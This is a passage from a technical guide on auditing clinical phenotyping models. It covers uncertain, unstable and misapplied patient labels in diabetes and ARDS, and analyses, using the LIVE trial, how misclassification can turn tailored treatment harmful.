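A phenotype that passes all of these checks and works on average can still be wrong for some of the patients assigned to it. These patients are edge cases, meaning that their assigned phenotype is uncertain, unstable or clinically wrong. Edge cases arise in several ways, and a check that finds one kind can miss another completely. For example, the model's confidence helps find patients on the border between two phenotypes, but not patients who have a different disease.

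It therefore makes sense to trace each wrong label back to the step that produced it. Clinicians did something similar in *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of AI models on difficult real patients. They sorted the failures into 18 kinds, ordered by the step where they happened, and noticed that a wrong treatment plan usually came from a finding the model had misread or left out two steps earlier.

### Patients between two phenotypes

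An assignment probability is the model's probability that a given patient belongs to a given phenotype. The margin is the gap between the patient's highest and second-highest probabilities. K-means produces only distances, so turning them into probabilities takes an assumption. The simplest is that each phenotype is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around its centroid, that all the clouds hold equally many patients, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The density of a cloud at distance *d* from its centre is then proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$. For a patient at distances of 1.0 and 1.1 from two centroids, the probability of the nearer phenotype is

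$$\frac{e^{-1.0^2/2}}{e^{-1.0^2/2}+e^{-1.1^2/2}} = \frac{0.607}{0.607+0.546} = 0.53$$

The other phenotype gets 47%, so the margin is only about 5 percentage points, yet the tool prints a single label.

The probability can also be too high. In each row below, the second centroid is 10% farther away than the first.

| Distance to nearer centroid | Distance to farther centroid | Probability of nearer phenotype |
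|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 5.0 | 5.5 | 93% |
| 10.0 | 11.0 | 99.997% |

The middle row is typical for a model with as many variables as SENECA, which has 29. If those variables were independent, a typical member of a cluster would be about √29, or 5.4, from its centroid. But medical variables are rarely independent, so the calculation counts some evidence more than once, as in latent class analysis, and the 93% is too high. It is therefore safer to use assignment probabilities to rank patients by how certain their assignments are than to decide whether a particular patient's assignment is certain enough.

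Bayoumi, Farooqi and colleagues (2024), in *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes*, sorted 348 Emirati patients into five groups and measured the overlap. Only 151 patients (43%) belonged to a single group with a probability of 1.0. The overlap was small in the severe insulin-resistant group (2 of 27 patients) and large in the mild age-related group (62 of 86). This criterion counts even a patient at 0.99 as overlapping, so fewer than 57% of the patients were probably close to a border between groups. The silhouette scores are puzzling, because the software gave 0.64 for the whole grouping, but the averages for the five groups ran from −0.28 to 0.13, and no average of those can reach 0.64. Still, Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that the overlap limits how useful the groups are for individual patients.

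Ignoring the probabilities also loses information about prognosis. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inflammatory phenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, tested a classifier that gives each patient a probability of being "hyperinflammatory", the more inflamed of the two phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). It applies that label when the probability is at least 0.5. They measured how well the label and the probability each predicted death within 30 days using the AUC, the chance that a random patient who died had a higher score than a random survivor (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.64 for the label and 0.70 for the probability among 938 patients from a Boston hospital, and 0.61 and 0.67 among 1,527 patients from other American hospitals.

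To find borderline patients, an auditor can sort patients by margin and start with the smallest margins. If the tool stores only labels, the auditor can shift each measurement by about the laboratory's normal error and see whose label changes.

### Patients with a different disease

A phenotyping program doesn't check whether the diagnosis is correct. An adult with slow autoimmune diabetes, in which the immune system gradually destroys the cells that make insulin, may be slim, with high blood sugar and little insulin. That is also the profile of the severe insulin-deficient group in type 2 diabetes. Someone with monogenic diabetes, caused by a fault in a single gene, can look similar. If no variable records antibodies or genes, the program can't distinguish these patients from those who belong in the group, and it may even place them close to the centroid, with a large margin.

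To guard against this, Bayoumi and colleagues tested patients for antibodies against GAD, an enzyme in the insulin-producing cells, and excluded those with autoimmune diabetes before clustering. The clustering used fasting glucose, fasting insulin, body mass index, HbA1c and age at diagnosis, none of which would reliably have identified these patients. A clinic that used the five variables without the antibody test would lose that protection. The antibody test doesn't detect monogenic diabetes, so even a screened cohort may contain a few patients who have it. Studies that screen out certain patients can't show how often a tool would misclassify those patients in a clinic that doesn't screen.

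In ARDS, doubt about the diagnosis can affect a whole cohort. The diagnosis requires signs of fluid or inflammation in both lungs on a chest image. Li and colleagues' second cohort came from a database without consistent imaging, so they included patients on a ventilator who had low oxygen and a known risk factor. Some of these patients may not have had ARDS, and they could not work out how many.

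Li and colleagues argue that any resulting bias was probably small because the hyperinflammatory patients still died more often, but this is weak evidence. According to the review *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, the same two phenotypes also occur in ventilated patients without ARDS, so mortality could differ between the phenotypes even if many of the diagnoses were wrong.

A second illness can also distort the label of a patient whose main diagnosis is right. Hyperinflammatory patients tend to have high bilirubin, but so do many people with chronic liver disease. *Characterizing Cardiovascular Function In The Inflammatory Subphenotypes of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, a study of 691 patients, found that the hyperinflammatory group's hearts pumped more blood against less resistance. The result held when the researchers excluded patients with chronic liver disease.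 This is a sensible check on the group finding, but it doesn't settle whether a particular patient's label comes from the lung condition or the liver disease.

To find these patients, an auditor has to look at information other than the model's variables. Useful signs include positive antibodies, diabetes that began at a young age in several generations of a family, a clear chest scan, and an old illness that explains the patient's most extreme value.

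### Patients unlike the training data

The last row of the table above shows why a high probability can be meaningless. A patient 10 units from one centroid and 11 from another is far from both, yet the probability of the nearer phenotype is almost 100%. The calculation only compares the phenotypes with each other and leaves out the possibility that the patient belongs to none of them.

The distance to the nearest centroid does reveal the problem. Under the same assumptions, with 29 variables, 99% of a cluster's members lie within about 7.0 of their centroid, so a distance of 10 is a clear warning. Real clusters have more outliers than bell-shaped ones, so an auditor should set the threshold from the distances of the actual training patients, for example at the 99th percentile, and flag anyone beyond it.

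Phenotypes are likely to describe people with rare diseases badly. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, notes that a medical dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of cases but only tens or hundreds of examples of a particular pathology, mostly of its most common variants. A clustering run can easily absorb ten unusual patients into a large group, where they barely move the centroid.

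Distance won't identify all of these patients, because a normal-looking value can mean something different in a different body. Pregnancy lowers creatinine, so a value of 1.0, healthy in most adults, may be a sign of kidney trouble in a pregnant woman, but the model would treat it as normal. In children, normal heart rate and blood pressure change with age, and the review *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* warns that adult phenotyping doesn't fully carry over to them. Unusual treatments cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues excluded patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, so their study can't support a label for such a patient. The simplest safeguard is to check each patient against the original study's exclusion criteria.

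Sometimes a whole hospital's patients differ from the training data. *Biological subphenotypes in patients hospitalized with suspected infection in Thailand* applied the two inflammatory phenotypes derived in North America to 585 Thai patients. It classified 61% of them as hyperinflammatory, and 78% of the 400 patients with at least two points on the SOFA scale of organ failure. The researchers call the 78% figure inconsistent with earlier reports.

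The labels did carry information, since 22% of the hyperinflammatory patients died within 28 days, against 4% of the others. But the hyperinflammatory group included patients from all three of the study's own phenotypes, and the labels didn't separate two of them. The Thai patients may really have been more inflamed, or the North American dividing line may be in the wrong place for them, and the labels alone can't show which. There is still good reason to look at the charts when a phenotype is two or three times as common as in the original study.

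### When a filled-in value decides the label

Suppose nobody had measured the platelets of patient G, the borderline case in the creatinine and platelet example. G's phenotype would then depend on how the software estimates the missing count. Filling the gap with the average, 200, puts G in cluster 2, while predicting 210 from G's other results puts G in cluster 1.

Missing values were common in the SENECA data, and they are common in ARDS databases too. Only 954 of the 1,527 patients in Li and colleagues' second cohort had complete data. Their classifier combines many decision trees and can work with missing values directly. When a branch of a tree tests a value that is missing, the classifier sends the patient in a default direction that it learned in training. A missing test can therefore push a patient towards a phenotype, even though the software hasn't visibly filled anything in. The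 patients with missing values also differed from the others in severity and mortality, so the gaps were not random.

Li and colleagues made five copies of the Boston cohort's data, each with different imputed values. The share of hyperinflammatory patients stayed between 34.8% and 35.7%, which they describe as highly stable assignment. But a group can stay the same size while some of its members change. Counting the patients whose label changed in at least one copy would show whether this happened.

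An auditor can compute that number, and doing so also produces a list of patients to review. When only one value is missing, the auditor can easily try values across its plausible range and see whether the label changes.

A substituted measurement is harder to notice than a missing value because the table looks complete. Comparing imputed copies of the data won't reveal it, since every copy contains the same substitute. The auditor has to check the definition and units of every input against those in the original study. The mix-up between bands (immature neutrophils) and all neutrophils in sepsis phenotyping showed why this check is needed.

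### Patients who change phenotype

A patient's phenotype can change within hours, so a label that was right when it was assigned can soon be wrong. Nearly half of the sepsis patients in San Diego changed phenotype within three hours. Patients with ARDS also change phenotype, though studies have mostly followed them over days. In the review *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (2025), Petrick, Mirus and colleagues describe an analysis of 3,743 patients with ARDS from COVID-19, which found two phenotypes using 44 clinical variables. Between the first and third day of intensive care, 33% switched from phenotype 1 to phenotype 2 and 27% switched from 2 to 1. These percentages seem more likely to be shares of each phenotype than of all patients, which would mean that about 30% of patients switched rather than 60%.

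Some of this switching is probably noise. If no patient's illness changed, but on each of the two days the program put a random 15% of patients in the wrong one of two phenotypes, the labels would differ for 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of patients. So a switching rate of 30% could reflect real changes in the illness, or mostly classifier errors.

The direction of the changes can help separate the two. The ARDS review that warned about children also describes a study that followed the inflammatory phenotypes for 30 days and found that the hyperinflammatory label was unstable, while the hypoinflammatory label was fairly stable. Recovery would explain this, since patients who improve leave the more severe group and usually don't return. Patients who enter a group because of extreme values also tend to have less extreme ones at the next measurement, even without treatment, which would produce the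 same pattern. Either way, "hyperinflammatory" may describe a phase of the illness better than a type of patient, so the label should include the time the program assigned it.

Another response is to define phenotypes by how patients change over time. *Bedside ventilatory settings guided by respiratory mechanics in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Chiumello, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups defined by the course of a patient's oxygen level: persistently low, gradually increasing and rapidly improving. These groups predicted prognosis and response to a ventilator setting called PEEP better than groups based on a single oxygen measurement. However, doctors have to observe the course before they can assign a patient to a group, which is too late for some decisions.

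To audit stability, the reviewer should recompute the phenotype at fixed times and compare the probabilities as well as the labels. If the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the label changes, but the patient was near the cutoff both times. A fall from 0.95 to 0.10 means either the patient changed a great deal or something went wrong with the data, and the chart will usually show which.

### Labels that depend on the test

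The same patient can belong to different phenotypes at the same moment, depending on how the phenotype is measured. Petrick and colleagues describe a study in which researchers looked for hyperinflammatory and hypoinflammatory groups in lung fluid instead of blood plasma, which most researchers use. The labels from the two fluids did not match. Plasma shows inflammation throughout the body, while lung fluid shows it at the site of the injury, so both labels may be accurate. Patients who were hyperinflammatory by lung fluid had a 28-day mortality of 28%, against 13% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

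A patient's phenotype can also depend on the statistical method. Another study that Petrick and colleagues cite ran both latent class analysis and ordinary clustering on a single cohort. Each method produced a group with more inflammation and higher mortality, but the two groups did not fully overlap. Patients whom the methods classify differently are edge cases, although each method alone may give them a confident label.

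Hospitals don't routinely measure the inflammatory proteins that define the ARDS phenotypes, so researchers built a bedside model that estimates the phenotype from 18 routine variables. Li and colleagues then simplified it by leaving out minute ventilation, the volume of air a patient breathes per minute. They trained the 17-variable version to reproduce the labels of the 18-variable one and report that the two agreed on all but one of 938 patients (99.9%).

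That figure is too optimistic, because they computed it on the same patients they had used to train the simpler model. They also ran a fairer test, in which they trained the model on four-fifths of the patients and predicted the labels of the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every patient's label. The AUC for reproducing the original label was then 0.98, which is still very good but isn't near-perfect agreement. If the scores within each phenotype follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 means that about 7% of patients fall on the wrong side of the best cut-off, or nearly 70 patients in this cohort.

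These errors can add up, because the 18-variable model only estimates the protein-based phenotype. If that model were wrong for 10% of patients and the simpler model gave a different label from it for another 7%, up to 17% would have a bedside label that differs from the protein-based one. Finding the true figure requires measuring the proteins in a sample of patients and comparing the labels directly.

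### Patterns made by care and not by disease

Hospital records describe illness and treatment together, and a program can easily confuse the two. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

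Patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than other patients because doctors knew they were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their mortality. The rule that asthma lowers risk was therefore correct as a forecast under normal care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could safely go home, because patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. A neural network had predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers chose a simpler model because nobody could read the network's rules, and it had probably learned the same pattern along with others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later used a method that graphs each variable's effect, so that doctors can find and correct an effect like that of asthma.

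A phenotype can also describe patients badly when its variables include treatments. Li and colleagues removed minute ventilation partly because it depends on how a hospital's doctors set the ventilator. But their model still uses vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which 91% of hyperinflammatory patients and 59% of the others received. They acknowledge that this could bias the labels. Identical patients could be assigned different phenotypes because their doctors start these drugs at different blood pressures. Test ordering can have a similar effect. In the asthma study by Mayer and colleagues, the model learned partly from whether patients had an allergy test at all.

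To check for this, an auditor can change only the treatment variable, from "yes" to "no", and see whether the label changes. If it does, the label depends on a doctor's decision, and the chart may explain why the doctor made it. The label may still be right, since the drug is also evidence of real shock. Another warning sign is a phenotype that is much more common in one hospital, or under one team of doctors, when the patients are otherwise alike.

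### Small groups behind a good average

Suppose a model is right for 50% of patients in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the total, and for 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 93%, which doesn't reveal the poor results in the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied programs that detect disease on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, they call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subgroups and the model may do badly on some of them.

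| What the program detects | Measure | All patients | Weak subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.90 for subtle fractures |
| Abnormality of a limb | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 for worn joints |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 for patients without a chest drain |

The worn joints are unlikely to matter much, because they are rarely urgent. The last row is alarming because the program did worst on patients with untreated collapsed lungs, whose lives were at risk and who needed the diagnosis most. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data already had one. The program did much better on patients with drains, with an AUC of 0.94, probably because it had partly learned to recognise the drains.

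Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found these subgroups in three ways, including two that relied on a radiologist. For hip fractures and limbs, a radiologist labelled subtypes so that the team could score the program on each one separately. Labelling works only for subgroups that somebody thinks of in advance. For collapsed lungs, a radiologist looked through the program's errors and noticed that many of the patients had no drain, a pattern that a tired or less experienced reader might have missed.

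They also searched by computer, running k-means on the program's internal description of each image and comparing clusters with many errors to clusters with few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster showed drains, against 84% of the low-error cluster, so anyone who looked at the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On the limb X-rays, the search found almost nothing useful, because worn joints made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

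### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

Researchers have since developed more sophisticated searches. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines their target, the error slice, as a group of cases whose average error exceeds the overall average by at least a chosen amount, and whose members are as alike as possible so that a person can interpret the group. If a program errs on 13% of all patients and the chosen amount is 10 percentage points, a slice must have an error rate of at least 23%.

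This definition needs a right answer for each patient, which a phenotype usually lacks. An auditor can substitute something observable, such as whether the bedside model disagrees with the protein test, whether the label changes between imputed copies, or whether a chart reviewer rejects the label. The auditor then looks for kinds of patient among whom these problems are concentrated. There are tools for doing this with patient data. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) proposed one, developed in a collaboration that included Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Most of the detailed evidence still comes from images.

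The most thorough recent test is by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a program to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from a collection of 223,228. A second, general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a clustering method sorted the X-rays into 15 groups based on similarities in these numbers and in the program's predictions. They scored the program on 22,281 test images. Its accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, but only from 0.80 to 0.94 when they grouped patients by recorded facts such as age, sex, race and type of image.

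The search seems to find real patterns when they are strong. When the team added a fake hospital tag and bright vertical lines to some images, the search recovered all four combinations of the two marks. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. After the team retrained the program to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is fairly small and was measured on only 200 images.

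But the worst group is less informative than it looks, because the clustering used the program's predictions and was almost bound to produce a group of positive ones. The group's sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, meaning that the program labelled nearly every image in it as an enlarged heart. The overall results imply that roughly 60% of the program's positive labels were correct, so a group made up of all the positives would have an accuracy of about 0.6, close to this group's 0.61. A fairer comparison would leave the predictions out of the clustering and measure how much of the gap remains.

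Several groups also had no clear explanation. Two groups of images showing support devices, such as tubes and lines, had similar recorded data, yet the program's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a specialist look for what the images in such a group have in common. If nobody finds anything, they still suggest sending future patients in that group to a specialist, which seems reasonable as long as the higher error rate also appears in new data.

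A difference in scores between subgroups can also mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicts which patients will keep using opioids after surgery. The model performed much better in Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than in White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, so it came at least partly from the mix of patients. A difference can also persist after adjustment. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, found that programs missed more abnormalities where the breast tissue was distorted, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. An auditor should make such adjustments before attributing a difference to a subgroup's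 defining feature.

### Whether people can use the results

After a computer search returns a set of cases, someone still has to work out what they share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 everyday photographs and asked them to describe where an object-recognition program was failing. One group, for example, seemed to show broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the program's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

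Students were correct 35% of the time when they saw a random selection of errors, 49% with groups found by the search method PlaneSpot, and 73% with groups found by another method, Domino. Only Domino's improvement was clearly larger than chance variation would explain. (Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of Domino.) So the searches can help, but even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

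It was also hard to tell which ones. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the search is designed to collect errors. Suppose a program handles photographs of broccoli on pizza well in general but fails on 15 of them. The search may group those 15 and leave out the hundreds of successes, so the person looking at them sees a convincing but false pattern.

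People also saw different patterns in the same photographs. Three students described each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%.

Clinicians might do better than the students because they know what to look for, or worse because a patient record is much harder to take in than a photograph. Bissoto and colleagues didn't test this; they used statistics to match their groups to recorded data. Some newer work, such as *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), aims to explain the failures automatically. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that machine-written descriptions were often nonsensical. Language models have improved a lot since then, but a fluent explanation can still be wrong for the same reason the students' explanations were.

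Johnson and colleagues added a step that remedies this. A reviewer who suspects that a phenotype fails in patients with chronic liver disease should gather all such patients, or a random sample of them, including those whose labels looked fine, and count the wrong labels.

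## What happens when treatment follows the wrong phenotype

A wrong phenotype label can harm a patient only once a doctor uses it to choose a treatment, and the amount of harm depends on how differently the treatment works in the two phenotypes. The best evidence on this harm comes from a French trial of patients with ARDS, in which doctors matched ventilator settings to the pattern of damage in each patient's lungs and misclassified about a fifth of the patients.

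### Prognosis and treatment effect

Suppose that 10% of patients in phenotype 1 die under usual care, and 40% in phenotype 2. The table adds two invented drugs.

| Treatment | Mortality in phenotype 1 | Mortality in phenotype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 10% | 40% |
| Drug A | 5% | 35% |
| Drug B | 5% | 50% |

Suppose drug A lowers mortality by 5 percentage points in both phenotypes. A doctor should give it to everyone, so a wrong label does no harm, even though the two phenotypes have very different prognoses. Now suppose drug B lowers mortality by 5 points in phenotype 1 but raises it by 10 points in phenotype 2. This difference in a treatment's effect between phenotypes is called a treatment interaction, and here it is 15 points. A patient who is given or denied drug B because of a wrong label could die as a result.

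Fluid treatment in ARDS may be a real case of this kind. *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes a reanalysis of a randomised trial that compared giving little fluid with giving more. These are the deaths within 90 days:

| Phenotype | Less fluid | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Hypoinflammatory | 26% | 18% |
| Hyperinflammatory | 40% | 50% |

More fluid was associated with mortality 8 percentage points lower in one phenotype and 10 points higher in the other, an interaction of 18 points. In a trial with equal numbers of each phenotype, overall mortality would differ by only 1 point, and doctors would conclude that the amount of fluid hardly matters.

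Prognosis does matter to treatment. A drug that prevents a fifth of deaths would lower mortality from 10% to 8% in phenotype 1 and from 40% to 32% in phenotype 2. If its side effects killed 3% of patients, it would be worth giving only in phenotype 2. But to make that decision, the doctor would need only a good estimate of the patient's risk, and an ordinary severity score may provide one as well as a phenotype does.

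Interactions are much harder to detect than overall effects. Suppose a trial estimates a drug's overall effect with a standard error of *s*. If two phenotypes each contain half the patients, the effect within each has a standard error of about √2 × *s*, and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 2*s*. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many patients, and detecting one half as large takes about 16 times as many. Researchers usually plan a trial to be just large enough to detect the overall effect, so they can easily miss a real interaction, and the interactions they do find tend to look larger than they are.

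### The LIVE trial

In focal ARDS, only the lower and back parts of the lungs have lost their air, while in non-focal (or diffuse) ARDS the damage is more widespread. This difference should matter for PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. High PEEP can reopen collapsed lung but also overstretch the parts that are already open. Rouby and Constantin (2026), in *The paradox of mechanical ventilation*, describe a small study in which a PEEP of 12 overstretched an average of 327 mL of lung in nine patients with focal ARDS, but only 49 mL in ten with diffuse ARDS.

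The LIVE trial tested whether matching ventilator settings to lung morphology would save lives (Constantin, Jabaudon and colleagues, 2019, *Personalised mechanical ventilation tailored to lung morphology versus low positive end-expiratory pressure*). The researchers randomly assigned 420 patients in 20 French intensive care units to tailored or standard ventilation, and analysed data from 400 of them.

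| Group | Breath size per kg of predicted body weight | PEEP | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 6 mL | Low | Early prone position (lying face down) encouraged |
| Tailored, focal | 8 mL | Low | Prone position |
| Tailored, non-focal | 6 mL | High | Recruitment manoeuvres (brief high pressure to reopen collapsed lung) |

In LIVE, doctors at each hospital, rather than an algorithm, looked at a scan before randomisation and decided whether the patient's ARDS was focal. *One-year patient outcomes based on lung morphology in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Blanchard, Godet and colleagues, 2022) reports that the doctors used a CT scan, or a chest X-ray if the patient was too ill to move. LIVE therefore shows what can happen to patients when treatment follows a classification error, but not how often a clustering program would make one.

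Tailoring made no difference to survival overall. The hazard ratio for death within 90 days, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.66. Experts then reviewed the classifications, as Spinelli, Grieco and Mauri (2019), in *A personalized approach to the acute respiratory distress syndrome*, recount, and judged 85 of the 400 patients (21%) misclassified. Deaths within 90 days differed sharply between the correctly classified and the misclassified:

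| Patients | Tailored ventilation | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 29 of 156 (19%) | 40 of 147 (27%) |
| Misclassified | 26 of 40 (65%) | 18 of 57 (32%) |
| All | 55 of 196 (28%) | 58 of 204 (28%) |

The standard-care figure in the first row comes from subtracting the misclassified patients from the whole group. Spinelli and colleagues instead give the published comparison, which excludes misclassified patients only from the tailored-ventilation group, so it compares 156 correctly classified patients with all 204 on standard care. Excluding them from both groups reduces the apparent benefit only slightly, from 9.8 points to 8.6, but a rough 95% interval for the smaller figure runs from about 1 point of harm to 18 points of benefit.

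The misclassified patients in the table also add up to 97 (24% of 400), not 85. This may be why Blanchard and colleagues give 24% for the whole trial. In *Changes in Plasma Soluble Receptor for Advanced Glycation End-Products Are Associated with Survival*, Jabaudon, Pereira and colleagues (2021) give 21% for the trial and 24% for the 235 patients whose blood they analysed.

### How far to trust the harm finding

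The finding of harm comes from a subgroup analysis of a trial designed to test something else, but it has more support than most such findings. Doctors classified the patients before randomisation, so chance decided which of the misclassified patients received tailored ventilation. The misclassified patients also don't seem to have been much sicker to begin with, because under standard care they died only slightly more often than the others. In the tailored group, 26 of the 40 misclassified patients died. If misclassification were unrelated to death in that group, about 11 would have died, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

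The size of the effect is harder to believe. Rouby and Constantin report that 31 of the 40 had diffuse ARDS that doctors had treated as focal, and that about 60% of these 31 died. Their intended treatment differed from standard care mainly in the size of each breath, 8 mL per kg instead of 6. Rouby and Constantin also describe a trial of 861 patients in which breaths of 12 mL per kg instead of 6 raised mortality from 31% to 40%. An increase of 2 mL per kg is unlikely to have done three times as much damage as an increase of 6.

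The other nine patients had focal ARDS that doctors had treated as diffuse, with high PEEP and recruitment manoeuvres. The mechanism is more convincing here, because Jabaudon and colleagues found that sRAGE, a protein that injured lung lining releases into the blood, rose over the first six days in focal patients who received the wrong strategy. But the whole trial had only nine such patients, and about 19 of the 26 deaths were among diffuse patients, in whom the wrong strategy had no significant effect on sRAGE.

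Rouby and Constantin (Constantin also led LIVE) write that the trial "demonstrated" that a mismatched strategy substantially increases mortality, and cite 80% mortality in focal patients on the wrong settings. That is about seven deaths among nine patients, so "suggested" would be fairer. Hindsight may also bias any review after a trial, because an expert who knows that a patient died on one strategy may be more willing to call the original classification wrong. Reviewers should therefore not know the outcome or the treatment. The mismatch probably did harm patients, but by less than the 33 points in the table.

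### How many errors tailoring can tolerate

Whether tailoring helps on average depends on how often the label is wrong and on how much a wrong match costs compared with what a right one gains. Let *B* be the fall in mortality, compared with usual care, when the treatment matches the patient's phenotype, and *H* the rise when it doesn't. If a fraction *e* of patients have the wrong label, the average gain is

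$$(1-e)B - eH$$

This is positive only when

$$e < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

With a benefit of 5 points and a harm of 15, the break-even error rate is 5/20, or 25%. At LIVE's error rate of 21%, the average gain is 0.79 × 5 − 0.21 × 15 = 0.8 points. Among 1,000 patients, tailoring would prevent about 40 deaths in the 790 with the right label and cause about 32 in the 210 with the wrong one. A hospital that looked only at its overall mortality would see a small improvement and miss the 15-point increase in each misclassified patient's risk of death.

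LIVE's figures give a benefit of 8.6 points and a harm of 33.4, so the break-even error rate is 20.5%. The error rate in the tailored group was almost the same, at 40 out of 196, or 20.4%. This match doesn't confirm the formula or the estimates, because all these numbers come from the same deaths. When two groups have the same overall mortality and similar error rates, the calculation has to come out close to break-even. But it does show that LIVE's overall result is consistent either with tailoring doing nothing or with tailoring helping most patients and harming enough of the others to cancel the benefit.

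An average error rate can also hide the fact that one label is wrong much more often than another. Rouby and Constantin's counts imply that doctors labelled 98 patients in the tailored group focal and 98 non-focal. The focal label was wrong for 31 patients (32%) and the non-focal label for 9 (9%). If tailoring lowers mortality by 5 points when either label is right and raises it by 15 when either is wrong, it would raise mortality by 1.3 points in the patients labelled focal and lower it by 3.2 points in those labelled non-focal. It would then be better to tailor treatment only for patients labelled non-focal and give the others usual care until someone had rechecked their scans.

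The same reasoning works for a single patient. If the label has a probability *p* of being right, the patient can expect to gain *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive only when *p* is above *H*/(*B* + *H*). With the same benefit and harm, this threshold is 75%. The patient from the previous section who had a 53% probability of belonging to the nearer phenotype would lose 4.4 points on average from treatment by label. Many tools assign a label at 50%, which is the right cut-off for treatment only if a mismatch does no more harm than a match does good. The probabilities also have to be accurate, and those from clustering are often too high.

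### Evidence from finished trials

Most evidence that phenotypes respond differently to drugs comes from trials that ended before anyone had defined the phenotypes. Researchers take the stored data, assign each patient a phenotype and compare the treatment's effect between the groups. *Current Insights into Clinical, Molecular, and Therapeutic Approaches to Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* traces the two inflammatory phenotypes of ARDS to one such analysis, which Calfee and colleagues published in 2014 using data from two completed ventilation trials. This method needs no new trial and keeps the advantage of randomisation, since the phenotype depends only on data from before treatment. But researchers can repeat it for many drugs, phenotypes and outcomes. If they tested ten treatments and none had a real interaction with phenotype, there would be a 40% chance that at least one test was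 significant at the 5% level.

Statins, which lower cholesterol and dampen inflammation, show the difficulty. *One syndrome, many diseases* reports that the HARP-2 trial compared simvastatin with placebo in ARDS and found no benefit in mortality or time off the ventilator. When researchers later divided the trial's 539 patients by phenotype, hyperinflammatory patients survived more often on simvastatin than on placebo at both 28 and 90 days, according to the review *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*. The review also reports that in the same analysis of another trial, SAILS, a different statin, rosuvastatin, did not help hyperinflammatory patients.

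The SAILS investigators suggested that the two drugs may act differently because one dissolves in fat and the other in water. The first result may also have been a false positive. *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* raises that possibility for the findings of Calfee and colleagues, and points out that after more than a decade no study has confirmed that selecting patients by these phenotypes improves their outcomes. The review *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes* is more positive about steroids, statins and muscle relaxants in hyperinflammatory patients, but also concludes that the evidence is retrospective and doesn't yet justify prescribing by phenotype.

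The choice of method adds further doubt. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (Acharya and Yener, 2026) describes a comparison by Sinha and colleagues of many ways of forming subgroups in three randomised ARDS trials. No method consistently found differences in treatment effect, and the conclusions often changed with the algorithm, the random start or the choice of biomarkers. Acharya and Yener themselves used several clustering methods on survey and diabetes data to decide who should receive a hypothetical intervention. The methods did about equally well on average, with no significant differences, but they could pick different people, so the choice of algorithm may matter a great deal for an individual patient.

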